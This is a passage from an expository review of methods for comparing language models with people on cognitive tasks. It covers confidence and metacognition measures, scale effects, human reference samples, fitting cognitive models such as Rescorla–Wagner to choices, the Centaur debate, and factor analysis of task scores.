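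The models' type-2 AUROC was .573, compared with .714 for people, and 47 models scored below the human average. Lower accuracy might explain part of the gap, since someone with better evidence about a question usually also has a better idea of whether their answer is right. But it can't explain all of it, because the models' probabilities were much more informative than the confidence they stated.

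To measure this, Hou and colleagues ran the 51 direct-answer models again and recorded the probabilities of the two options when the model began its answer. The software listed only the 20 most probable tokens, so they could make the comparison only where both options were on the list. In the 41 models with at least 40 usable items out of 80, the AUROC was .763 for the probabilities and .569 for stated confidence on the same items. The probabilities were more informative in 39 of these models. Hou and colleagues chose the 40-item threshold after seeing the data, so the AUROC for the probabilities across all 48 models where they could calculate it is more reliable. It was .705, about the same as for people.

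A model can therefore compute something that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones without this showing in its stated confidence. The two measures were only weakly correlated within each model. An evaluator relying only on stated confidence would wrongly conclude that these models had almost no information about their own errors. Neither measure shows whether the models use that information to decide what to do, such as declining to answer.

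Bets are another way to measure confidence without asking for a number. In the human study that Hou and colleagues adapted, 40 people learned a grammar from examples, used it to classify strings of letters, and bet sweets on their answers. The models could bet one sweet or two, but 37 of the 54 made the same bet every time. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7 percent of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet.

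A model that always places the same bet may still be able to judge its own answers. If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, a participant who expects to be right more than half the time wins most on average by always betting high. However, only eight of the 37 models always bet high, and the other 29 always bet low.

A simpler explanation is that many models preferred a particular label. In the second run, Hou and colleagues called the bets A and B and swapped which letter stood for the higher one. Thirty of the 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whatever it stood for. Only seven usually chose the same amount after the letters were swapped. Without the swap, a researcher could easily have misread a preference for a letter or number as caution. The same check is worth making whenever a model chooses between labelled options.

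### Do larger models come closer to people?

The averages so far include many small models. The table shows the differences between the models' averages and the human averages, for the whole set and for the nine direct-answer models with at least 27 billion parameters. A positive difference means the models' average was higher.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Difference, all models | Difference, nine largest |
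|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back false alarms on ordinary non-targets | 7.1% | 32.8% | +25.7 points | +35.1 points |
| Extra Stroop errors on conflicting trials | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | +32.0 points | +4.3 points |
| Extra flanker errors on conflicting trials | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | +6.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Forward minus backward digit span accuracy | 4.7 points | 41.9 points | +37.2 points | +15.1 points |
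| Operation span, letters in the right position | 76.3% | 58.2% | −18.2 points | +14.3 points |
| Type-2 AUROC of stated confidence | .714 | .573 | −.141 | −.026 |

The larger models were much closer to people on the Stroop task and in how well their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers. They did better than people on operation span. But on the 2-back task, their false-alarm rate was even higher than that of the full set of models, and seven of the nine exceeded the human average. A claim that scale makes models more humanlike, based on an average over all 13 paradigms, would therefore hide changes in opposite directions.

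Nine models are too few for precise estimates. The 95 percent interval for the difference between their AUROC and people's runs from −.140 to .101, so they could be almost as far below people as the whole set is, or well above them. A separate analysis of all the models gives better evidence of improvement. In it, AUROC rises by about .12 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The same kind of analysis did not find a reliable trend for Stroop interference.

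Poor performance among small models doesn't explain the 2-back result either. Thirty-two models met Hou and colleagues' minimum standard by accepting targets significantly more often than non-targets, and these models had as large an excess of false alarms as the whole set. But the standard was low, and nineteen of the models that met it had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on targets and on non-targets) below 60 percent, where guessing would give 50.

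Hou and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't include the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The false-alarm rate of .328 comes from this particular set of models, most of which answered without reasoning, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the error rate of language models in general.

### One answer or many

A single answer can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, a study of AI agents that diagnose faults in software systems, shows how much this can matter.

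The 2026 study ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol than with Luna. But the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36 percent with Luna to 7–8 percent with Sol. With Luna, one agent's score ranged from 62 to 76 percent across the three runs and another's from 66 to 71 percent, so a single run of each could have put either agent ahead.

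Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this problem in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each.

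The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right but averaged only 85.8 percent on the strict measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single answers and 92.4 percent on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent on whole families, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

Part of this drop occurs because even rare errors add up over 16 answers. If Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of getting each answer right, it would have completed only about 70 percent of the families. It actually completed 92.4 percent, so its errors were concentrated in relatively few families. Averaging all the answers together would hide this pattern, which matters because a model with a few persistent weaknesses needs a different remedy from one that makes occasional slips everywhere.

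The scores also don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weaknesses. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Vision errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 79 of the 136 families include images. The results are therefore a poor guide to how consistent the same models would be on a text version of the n-back task.

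It is also unclear whether people would be more consistent. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models' scores, even though each original question in the final set had been answered correctly by at least three of them. There is no human figure for 16 correct answers out of 16. People might make careless mistakes on different questions each time, which could make their score on whole families quite low.

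*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a small step towards such a comparison. Seventy people answered questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces Chicago and then turns right. When they later saw their missed questions again, their second answers were moderately consistent with their first. Repeating a question helps distinguish a stable misunderstanding from a slip. But the study repeated only missed questions, so the results can't show how often people would have changed a correct answer. A full comparison would repeat every question for both people and models.

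### What makes a human reference adequate

A human reference has to include enough people for the comparison being made. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with some trick questions, nine participants averaged 83.7 percent. The benchmark's website used to say that this was better than every model, the best of which had scored 81.9 percent, but the claim is now crossed out. Nine participants were too few to support that claim well. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, for instance, the 95 percent interval for the human average would extend almost 8 points in either direction, so a gap of 1.8 points would be far too small to interpret.

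The participants must also represent the people the claim is about. Burnell and colleagues propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Participants should have the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. The evaluator would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms, which is more informative than saying it is above or below "human level". On a task where people vary widely, a model can score well below the average and still do better than a third of them.

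This comparison requires a score for each person, which researchers don't always publish. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a dataset called ReliabilityBench with answers from 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78. The dataset has no information about individual participants, so researchers can't use it to compare a model with younger and older adults separately, for example. Records from a cognitive task should also identify each trial's condition. Otherwise, researchers can compare overall accuracy but not false alarms on lures.

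For most of their tasks, Hou and colleagues had records for individual people, which they used to measure how many human standard deviations each model was from the human average. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 percent of the models were over one standard deviation away. By this measure, a model looks closer to people on tasks where people differ greatly from one another, even if the gap in the original units is large.

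Human sample size was a minor problem for their comparison. Of the 104 differences whose 95 percent intervals excluded zero when they treated the human averages as exact, 95 still did when they allowed for sampling error in the human data. A more serious limitation is that no people took the text versions of the tasks. The differences therefore combine the effect of changing the task with any difference between people and models, and recruiting more people for the original versions wouldn't separate the two.

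Researchers should at least report such mismatches. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of human participants, their results and any important differences between the human and model versions of the test. The same information would be useful for cognitive tasks.

Giving people the text version would be better still. For the 2-back task, this means leaving all the earlier letters on the screen and removing the time limit. People would probably then make fewer false alarms than the 7.1 percent in the original data, since they could check the letter two places back. If so, the current comparison understates how unusual the models' false alarms are. If people made many more errors than expected, the text format would be the more likely cause of the errors. Researchers who want to compare memory still need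 to give people the original version, but the text version is the right comparison for testing whether a model applies the 2-back rule as well as a person who can see the same letters.

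## Fitting cognitive models to a language model's choices

Hit rates and false alarms suit tasks like 2-back, where each answer is right or wrong. In a learning task, researchers can interpret a choice only if they know the earlier outcomes, and two participants can earn the same reward with different strategies. To tell the strategies apart, researchers use a *cognitive model*, a mathematical account of the process that produces choices, with parameters fitted to behaviour. A cognitive model often has only a handful of parameters, compared with billions in a language model, and each describes a specific feature of the process, such as how quickly the participant learns.

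### Repeating or switching in the two-step task

In the two-step task, which Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3, a participant chooses a spaceship and then an alien to trade with. A ship flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time (a *common* transition) and to the other planet 30 percent of the time (a *rare* transition). Each planet has two aliens, who hand over treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of handing over treasure changes slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

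A *model-free* learner keeps a value for each ship, raising it after treasure and lowering it after junk, wherever the ship landed. A *model-based* learner also uses a model of the task, meaning its knowledge of which ship usually goes where. After treasure on a rare trip, the model-free learner is therefore more likely to take the same ship again, while the model-based learner is more likely to switch.

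Suppose a researcher records how often two participants take the same ship again after each kind of trial:

| Transition | Outcome | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | treasure | .80 | .80 |
| Common | junk | .55 | .50 |
| Rare | treasure | .60 | .80 |
| Rare | junk | .75 | .50 |

The reward effect is the average probability of repeating after treasure minus the average after junk. For the first participant:

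reward effect = (.80 + .60)/2 − (.55 + .75)/2 = .05

The interaction is the effect of treasure after common transitions minus its effect after rare ones:

interaction = (.80 − .55) − (.60 − .75) = .40

Treasure makes this participant more likely to repeat the choice after a common transition but less likely after a rare one, which points to model-based choice. For the second participant, the reward effect is .30 and the interaction is 0. Treasure has the same effect after both kinds of transition, which points to model-free choice. A participant who mixes the two strategies shows both a reward effect and an interaction.

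Coda-Forno and colleagues measured "model-basedness" in CogBench with a regression version of this calculation. They note that both strategies earn the same reward on average in their version of the task, so a model's score could not show which one it used.

The interaction shows that a participant's choices depend on the kind of transition, but not how the participant makes those choices. A participant could follow a memorised rule, such as "switch after treasure on a rare trip", without working out the value of either ship. This is a particular concern with language models, which may have read about the task and its expected results. Replacing the spaceships with something else would not rule out a memorised rule, because the same rule works in any story.

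### Fitting parameters to a sequence of choices

The probability of repeating a choice depends on more than the previous trial. A fitted cognitive model uses the whole sequence. One of the simplest is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which researchers often use for choices between two slot machines. After each choice, it updates the value V of the chosen machine:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and r − V is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that error the learner adds to the old value. A second equation turns the values into the probability of choosing machine 1:

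p(machine 1) = exp(βV₁) / [exp(βV₁) + exp(βV₂)]

If β is 0, the learner chooses at random. The higher β is, the more consistently the learner picks the machine with the higher value.

Suppose both values start at .5 and β is 2.5. The participant tries machine 1 and wins, so r is 1. With a learning rate of .5, the machine's value rises to .75 and the probability of choosing it again is 65 percent. With a learning rate of .1, the value rises only to .55 and the probability is 53 percent. If the participant chooses machine 1 again, the choice slightly favors the higher learning rate.

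*Likelihood fitting* repeats this calculation for every trial and searches for the parameter values that make the participant's actual choices most probable. Researchers usually report the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(choice on trial t)

T is the number of trials, and a lower NLL means a better fit. Guessing between two options gives an NLL of .693. An NLL of .51 means the model gave the actual choices a geometric average probability of about 60 percent.

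For the two-step task, the cognitive model also needs a model-based value for each ship:

model-based value = Σ (chance of reaching a planet × value of that planet)

For instance, suppose the best alien on the red planet has a value of .8 and the best on the blue planet .3. Ship A, which usually flies to red, has a model-based value of .7 × .8 + .3 × .3 = .65, and ship B has one of .45. Suppose the model-free values, which ignore where the ships usually go, are .40 for A and .50 for B. A weight τ combines the two kinds of value. If τ is .75, mostly model-based, ship A has the higher combined value, .59 to .46. If τ is .25, ship B's is slightly higher, .49 to .46. The fitted τ therefore estimates how model-based the participant's strategy is. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with five parameters, including one for a tendency to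 repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome.

### Model comparison and parameter recovery

Fitting gives an estimate of every parameter even if the participant was doing something entirely different. Researchers therefore compare several cognitive models. One with more parameters can usually fit the same choices better, so they either test each on choices that they did not use for fitting or apply a penalty. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a common choice:

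AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability of all the choices under the best-fitting parameter values. A lower AIC is better, but the model with the lowest AIC is only the best of those the researcher included.

Researchers also need to check that the data are sufficient to estimate the parameters. In a *parameter recovery* test, they simulate a participant with known parameter values, fit the cognitive model to the simulated choices, and see whether the fitted values match the original ones. They can check model comparison in a similar way, by simulating choices from each candidate model and seeing whether the comparison selects the model that generated them.

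Recovery can fail because different parameters have similar effects. In the slot-machine example, after a single win, a learning rate of .5 with β at 1 and a learning rate of .25 with β at 2 both give a 56 percent probability of repeating the choice. A longer sequence can distinguish them, because the learning rate also determines how quickly old outcomes lose their influence. But if a participant always picks the same machine, even a long sequence reveals little about the learning rate. The simulations should therefore have as many trials as the real experiment and similar kinds of choices. In CogBench's learning task, language models made 24 choices in each of four casinos, so a recovery test should use sequences of that length.

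Even a parameter that researchers can recover may mean something different for a language model than for a person. The language model's weights don't change during the task, and the prompt lists the earlier outcomes. A fitted learning rate describes how much recent outcomes influence its choices compared with older ones, but isn't evidence that it stores a value and updates it after each trial. Coda-Forno and colleagues also switched off the randomness in the language models' output, so a low β would suggest that the fitted equation misses something that affects their answers, rather than that they choose randomly in the usual sense.

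### A model that predicts choices but can't make them

A cognitive model can fit a participant's choices well and still fail to behave like the participant. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reversal task. One slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the rates swap after 50 trials. A participant who learns will move to the other machine some trials after the swap.

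A cognitive model can fit a participant's choices well without using rewards, just by predicting that the participant will repeat the last choice. If the participant switches once in 100 trials, this prediction is wrong once. The fit is good because each prediction is based on the participant's actual previous choice. When the model is run on its own choices instead, it tends to stay with the first machine and doesn't respond to the swap.

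Researchers should therefore simulate a fitted model on its own choices and check whether it shows the effect the task was designed to produce. In the two-step task, for example, simulated choices from a model fitted to the first participant above should show an interaction near .40.

### CogBench

CogBench was an early attempt to apply these methods to many language models at once. It has seven experiments and ten behavioural measures, such as learning rate, model-basedness and risk-taking. Some measures come from fitted cognitive models and others from regressions or simple scores. The 2024 preprint covers 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2, which are all long out of date.

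Coda-Forno and colleagues measured optimism bias by fitting two learning rates instead of one, the first for outcomes better than expected and the second for outcomes worse than expected. In people, the first rate is usually higher. Almost all of the seven language models examined most closely in the preprint had a very strong optimism bias. In a task with urns and coloured balls, the same seven models gave much more weight to the starting probabilities than to the ball drawn, whereas people give the two similar weight.

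Larger models earned higher scores and were more model-based. GPT-4 was considerably more model-based than people. The finding on size is somewhat uncertain because companies often don't publish parameter counts, so Coda-Forno and colleagues used the best available estimates.

They also examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Across the ten measures, models with this training were on average 11.7 percent closer to people than models without it. The training was also associated with models judging their own accuracy better. Models with and without the training often differ in other ways, but the regression analyses accounted for which models were versions of the same original, so the result about judging accuracy is more convincing than a simple comparison of averages.

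Coda-Forno and colleagues tested how changing the prompt affected five models. Asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy on the urn problems by 9 percent and model-basedness by 65 percent. Asking it to first take a step back and identify the relevant principles raised accuracy by 3 percent and model-basedness by 119 percent. A strategy estimate therefore applies to a language model with a particular prompt. Because a brief request to reason made this much difference, the 2024 estimates are a poor guide to models trained to reason at length before they answer.

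Some later work with written reasoning aims instead to predict people's choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model on people's choices between gambles. The model's written reasoning causally affected how accurately it predicted those choices. This finding concerns how the model makes predictions, and doesn't show whether it would choose between gambles as people do.

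### Centaur

CogBench uses cognitive models as theories of a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did the reverse and trained a language model, Centaur, as a model of people. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and added trainable parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained these on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments that they had converted to text, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions or the rest of the text.

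Binz and colleagues held out 10 percent of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. One was a two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, whereas the most similar training experiments had two. A third used logical reasoning problems, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better.

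| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | .44 | .58 | .56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | .51 | .63 | .61 |
| Three slot machines | .42 | .62 | .98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments, but the comparison favoured Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all the training participants and used it to predict the new ones. As Namazova and colleagues point out, researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately and test it on that person's remaining choices. Centaur could adjust to each new participant using the earlier choices in its prompt, whereas a cognitive model with a fixed learning rate could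 not adjust to an unusually fast learner.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they trained a regression to predict brain activity from the activations, then tested it on scans they had not used for training. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's. The advantage was much smaller for scans of five people reading sentences, where it averaged .007 in correlation and was not statistically significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues concluded that training on behaviour had brought Centaur's internal representations closer to human brain activity. The two-step result supports this only in the limited sense that Centaur's activations contain more information useful for predicting the scans than Llama's do. It doesn't show that Centaur and people make choices in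 the same way.

### Centaur's own choices

Binz and colleagues agree that a model should be tested on choices it makes itself, and call this a much stronger test than predicting the next choice. In their simulations of the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 points against 52.8) and explored the less familiar option to a similar degree. In the two-step task, its simulated participants were a mix of model-free, model-based and intermediate learners, much like the human participants.

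In the horizon task, however, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated choices did not change with the number of choices left in the way people's do. This doesn't necessarily contradict Binz and colleagues' results, because Binz and colleagues examined total reward and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues examined how often Centaur chose the better machine at each point. A simulation can match people on one measure and fail on another, so researchers should decide beforehand which effects it has to reproduce.

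In the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but changed machines less reliably when it made its own choices. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to switch at random. The comparison was with choices simulated from a Rescorla–Wagner model, so it doesn't directly show a difference from people. The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, used human data and was new to Centaur. Centaur kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did, and a specialised model predicted and simulated choices better than Centaur.

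### Removing or changing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs a description of a task to predict people's choices in it. They used the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. In another, they removed everything except the sequence of choices. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

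Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. When given only the sequence of choices, it did so on two of the four. Its predictions were best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

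The condition with only the choices is the best evidence for this view, because nobody could work out the task from a list of letters. The misleading instruction to always press J is harder to interpret, because Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict a participant's next choice, and in the record the participant had not always pressed J. Even a system that understood the instruction perfectly should have ignored it when predicting that person's choices. A fairer test would change the instructions for human participants too and see whether Centaur predicts how their choices change.

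In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu trace much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. They found that Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when it wasn't given the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when it wasn't given the choice history. People tend to repeat or alternate choices, so using these patterns is legitimate for prediction. But a psychologist studying how people respond to rewards could easily mistake accurate predictions based on these habits for an explanation of how people learn.

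### The LAPITHS comparison

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that other language models could match Centaur on the two-step task without its special training. They gave five models a file about the task, and software retrieved information from it for each trial. Centaur's published NLL was .51, compared with .54 for Llama 4 Maverick, .55 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, .56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and .58 for DeepSeek-R1. Da Pelo and colleagues call the difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick negligible because it was not statistically significant (p = .095).

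This evidence is weak. The file given to the models showed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which the human participants could not know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the NLL rose to .669 for Llama 4 Maverick and .688 for GPT-5.1, close to the .693 expected from guessing. They also had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like.

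Their brain comparison has a similar problem. They asked three of the models to write activity values for 14 brain regions, and these values had correlations of .86 to .93 with people's. But the prompt included an example of typical values, and a model could get a high correlation by repeating roughly the same pattern on every trial. Repetition would not work in Binz and colleagues' analysis, which tested how well activations predicted changes within each region. The result shows, as Da Pelo and colleagues argue, that a high correlation with brain data can be easy to get, but it hardly affects the correlation reported for Centaur.

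Their conceptual argument is stronger. Very different processes can produce the same choices, and Binz and colleagues trained Centaur specifically to reproduce people's choices, so a good match is weak evidence of a humanlike process. Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur against four requirements drawn from theories of human learning and decided that it met only one, keeping information available during a trial. It lacks a human limit on memory and doesn't change its parameters as it learns. They also judged that it has no explicit mechanism for combining the chances of reaching each planet with the planets' values. This judgement is premature because they based it on Centaur's general design and did not search its activations for those quantities.

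### From prediction to an explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts choices well but deny that it explains them. They argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, and that it lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when the experiment changes in simple ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in the group's tests. Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur passed such tests, it would not be clear what psychologists had learned about the mind.

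Binz and colleagues partly answer this, because they also used Centaur to improve a cognitive model that people can understand. In the experiment, participants compared two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers prompted a version of DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur, with an AIC of 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5.

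Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. For example, if only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B, the rule always picks B, by two ratings to one, but some people pick A. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and following the better experts. The AIC fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

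The weighted average explains the choices by describing what information people use and how they combine it. Centaur showed that the remaining choices were predictable and worth explaining. This makes it useful even though nobody fully understands it, and whether or not it thinks like a person. But this is one example, and the final model still needs to be tested on new participants and new sets of ratings.

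Researchers may also be able to do without Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes GeCCo, a method by Rmus and colleagues in which a language model writes candidate cognitive models as computer code. The resulting models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models written by researchers, and a psychologist can read their equations. Researchers could use the same method on a language model's own choices, which may follow a strategy that no psychologist has proposed for people. They would still need to check that the selected equations can reproduce those choices in simulation and predict what the language model does when the task changes.

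## Whether scores on several tasks add up to an ability

A model might do well on 2-back, operation span and backward digit span, and careful controls can show that it solved each task in the intended way. But anyone who concludes that it has a good working memory is also predicting that it will cope with untested tasks that require holding and manipulating information.

Psychologists look for three kinds of evidence before accepting that several tasks measure the same ability. Participants who do well on one of the tasks should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). Scores on these tasks should correlate more with each other than with scores on tasks for other abilities (*discriminant validity*). They should also predict performance elsewhere, such as on a new task or in practical work that depends on the ability (*predictive validity*).

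*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains why correlated scores on tasks meant to test the same ability are not enough to show that the tasks measure it. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia, the models differ in something, but there is no reason to call it mathematical ability. Benchmark developers have often left such questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences, called for better standards for establishing construct validity, and offered a checklist for new benchmarks.

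### Factor analysis

Suppose a group of people take four tasks, and their scores have these invented correlations:

| | 2-back | Operation span | Stroop | Flanker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 1 | .64 | .16 | .16 |
| Operation span | .64 | 1 | .16 | .16 |
| Stroop | .16 | .16 | 1 | .64 |
| Flanker | .16 | .16 | .64 | 1 |

*Factor analysis* tries to explain a table like this with a few unobserved variables, called factors, that each influence several scores:

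score = (loading on factor 1 × factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × factor 2) + error

A loading measures how strongly a task reflects a factor. When two tasks reflect the same single factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Two factors reproduce the table exactly. If 2-back and operation span both have a loading of .8 on one factor, their correlation is .8 × .8 = .64, and the same is true of Stroop and flanker on the other factor. If the factors correlate at .25, the correlation between 2-back and Stroop is .8 × .25 × .8 = .16. A psychologist would probably call the factors working memory and inhibition, but these names come from knowing the tasks, not from the calculation.

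A researcher can run an exploratory factor analysis, letting every task load on every factor and looking at which tasks load on the same ones, or a confirmatory analysis, deciding beforehand which tasks belong to which factor and testing how well that arrangement fits the scores.

Now suppose a group of language models take the same tasks and all six correlations are .64. One factor with loadings of .8 is enough to explain them. It would be easy to call this factor general intelligence, but larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If each score correlates .8 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the tasks have nothing else in common, the correlations between tasks will also be .8 × .8 = .64. A researcher can check for this with a partial correlation, which removes the influence of size:

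partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tasks, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with log size. In this example the result is (.64 − .64)/.36 = 0. If 2-back and operation span had correlated at .82 instead, the result would be .5, and size alone could not explain the correlation between them.

Sühr and colleagues point out that the amount of training data could have the same effect as size. Two models with equal parameter counts may have been trained very differently, so controlling for size doesn't remove everything that makes one model generally better than another. It can also remove real differences in ability. If larger models do have better working memory, a correlation that disappears after controlling for size may still have reflected working memory.

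### How much of the correlation comes from size

Kearns analysed how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 tasks, such as logical deduction and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it was still .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Parameter count therefore explains only part of the correlation between tasks.

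An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced a dominant general factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then built a model that included parameter count and assumed an S-shaped relation between capabilities and scores, because multiple-choice scores level off near chance and near perfect. This model produced three factors instead, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent, and Kearns concluded that the general factor had mostly reflected model size. However, a version that kept the S-shaped relation but left out parameter count gave almost the same result, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. The general factor therefore seems to have split because of the S-shaped relation, and the argument about size is weaker than Kearns suggests.

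Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time. For the best-performing language models, the new model's average error was lower than an established method's (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### CogBattery's five groups

Hou and colleagues did an analysis similar to Kearns's, but with the 13 cognitive tasks of CogBattery instead of benchmark questions. They used one overall score per task for each of 54 models. The scores shared two dimensions, the first of which accounted for 39 percent of the variance and correlated .80 with log parameter count. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of model size from every score, there were still two dimensions, and the first accounted for 27 percent of the variance.

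The second dimension contrasted n-back and flanker with betting and word-list learning. It changed a lot depending on which model families were in the sample, and it had no reliable connection to measures of bias towards particular answers, so naming it would be premature.

Hou and colleagues then asked whether the usual psychological categories help predict a model's scores. They had sorted the tasks into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events), social reasoning and metacognition. If models differ in working memory specifically, a model's digit span and operation span should help predict its n-back score even after accounting for how well it performs in general.

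To test this, they left out one model family at a time. They predicted each of its scores first from its general level on the other 12 tasks, and then also from its results on the other tasks in the same category. The extra information reduced the prediction error by 3.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −5.9 to 6.0, so it may not have helped. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6 percent did at least as well as the psychological grouping. Grouping the tasks by answer format didn't reliably help either.

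In data from 345 people on five of the tasks, correlations within a category were .16 higher on average than correlations between categories, whereas in the models they were .02 lower. This difference between people and models is uncertain, because its interval includes zero. Digit span and n-back, both in the working-memory category, correlated at .32 in people but only .08 in models. Digit span and Stroop, which are in different categories, correlated at .44 in models but .06 in another group of people. The text versions of digit span and Stroop may both mainly test whether a model can follow a simple instruction about text it is given.

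Hou and colleagues warn that failing to find a reliable advantage for the psychological categories doesn't show that they are no better than random ones, and that a test of 13 adapted paradigms can't show that models lack the abilities in question.

Hou and colleagues also checked what their method could have detected by simulating 100 sets of scores with categories about as distinct as in the human data. The interval for the improvement in prediction excluded zero in only 26 of them, so this test would usually miss an effect of that size. The comparison with random groupings was much more sensitive: in 97 of the 100 simulations, at most 5 percent of random groupings matched the true one. In the actual data, 14.6 percent did, which is some evidence that the categories are less distinct in models than in people, at least for these tasks. It isn't strong evidence, because the human estimate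 comes from only five tasks and the simulation was added after the results were known.

A more basic limit of any such analysis is that factors describe only how models differ. If all 54 models were equally good at keeping letters in order, that ability would contribute nothing to the correlations, even though they all had it.

### Benchmarks that share a format

Tests written for AI also have problems with discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Giving each model separate scores for reasoning and knowledge, instead of a single score for both, hardly improved predictions of whether it would answer a particular question correctly.

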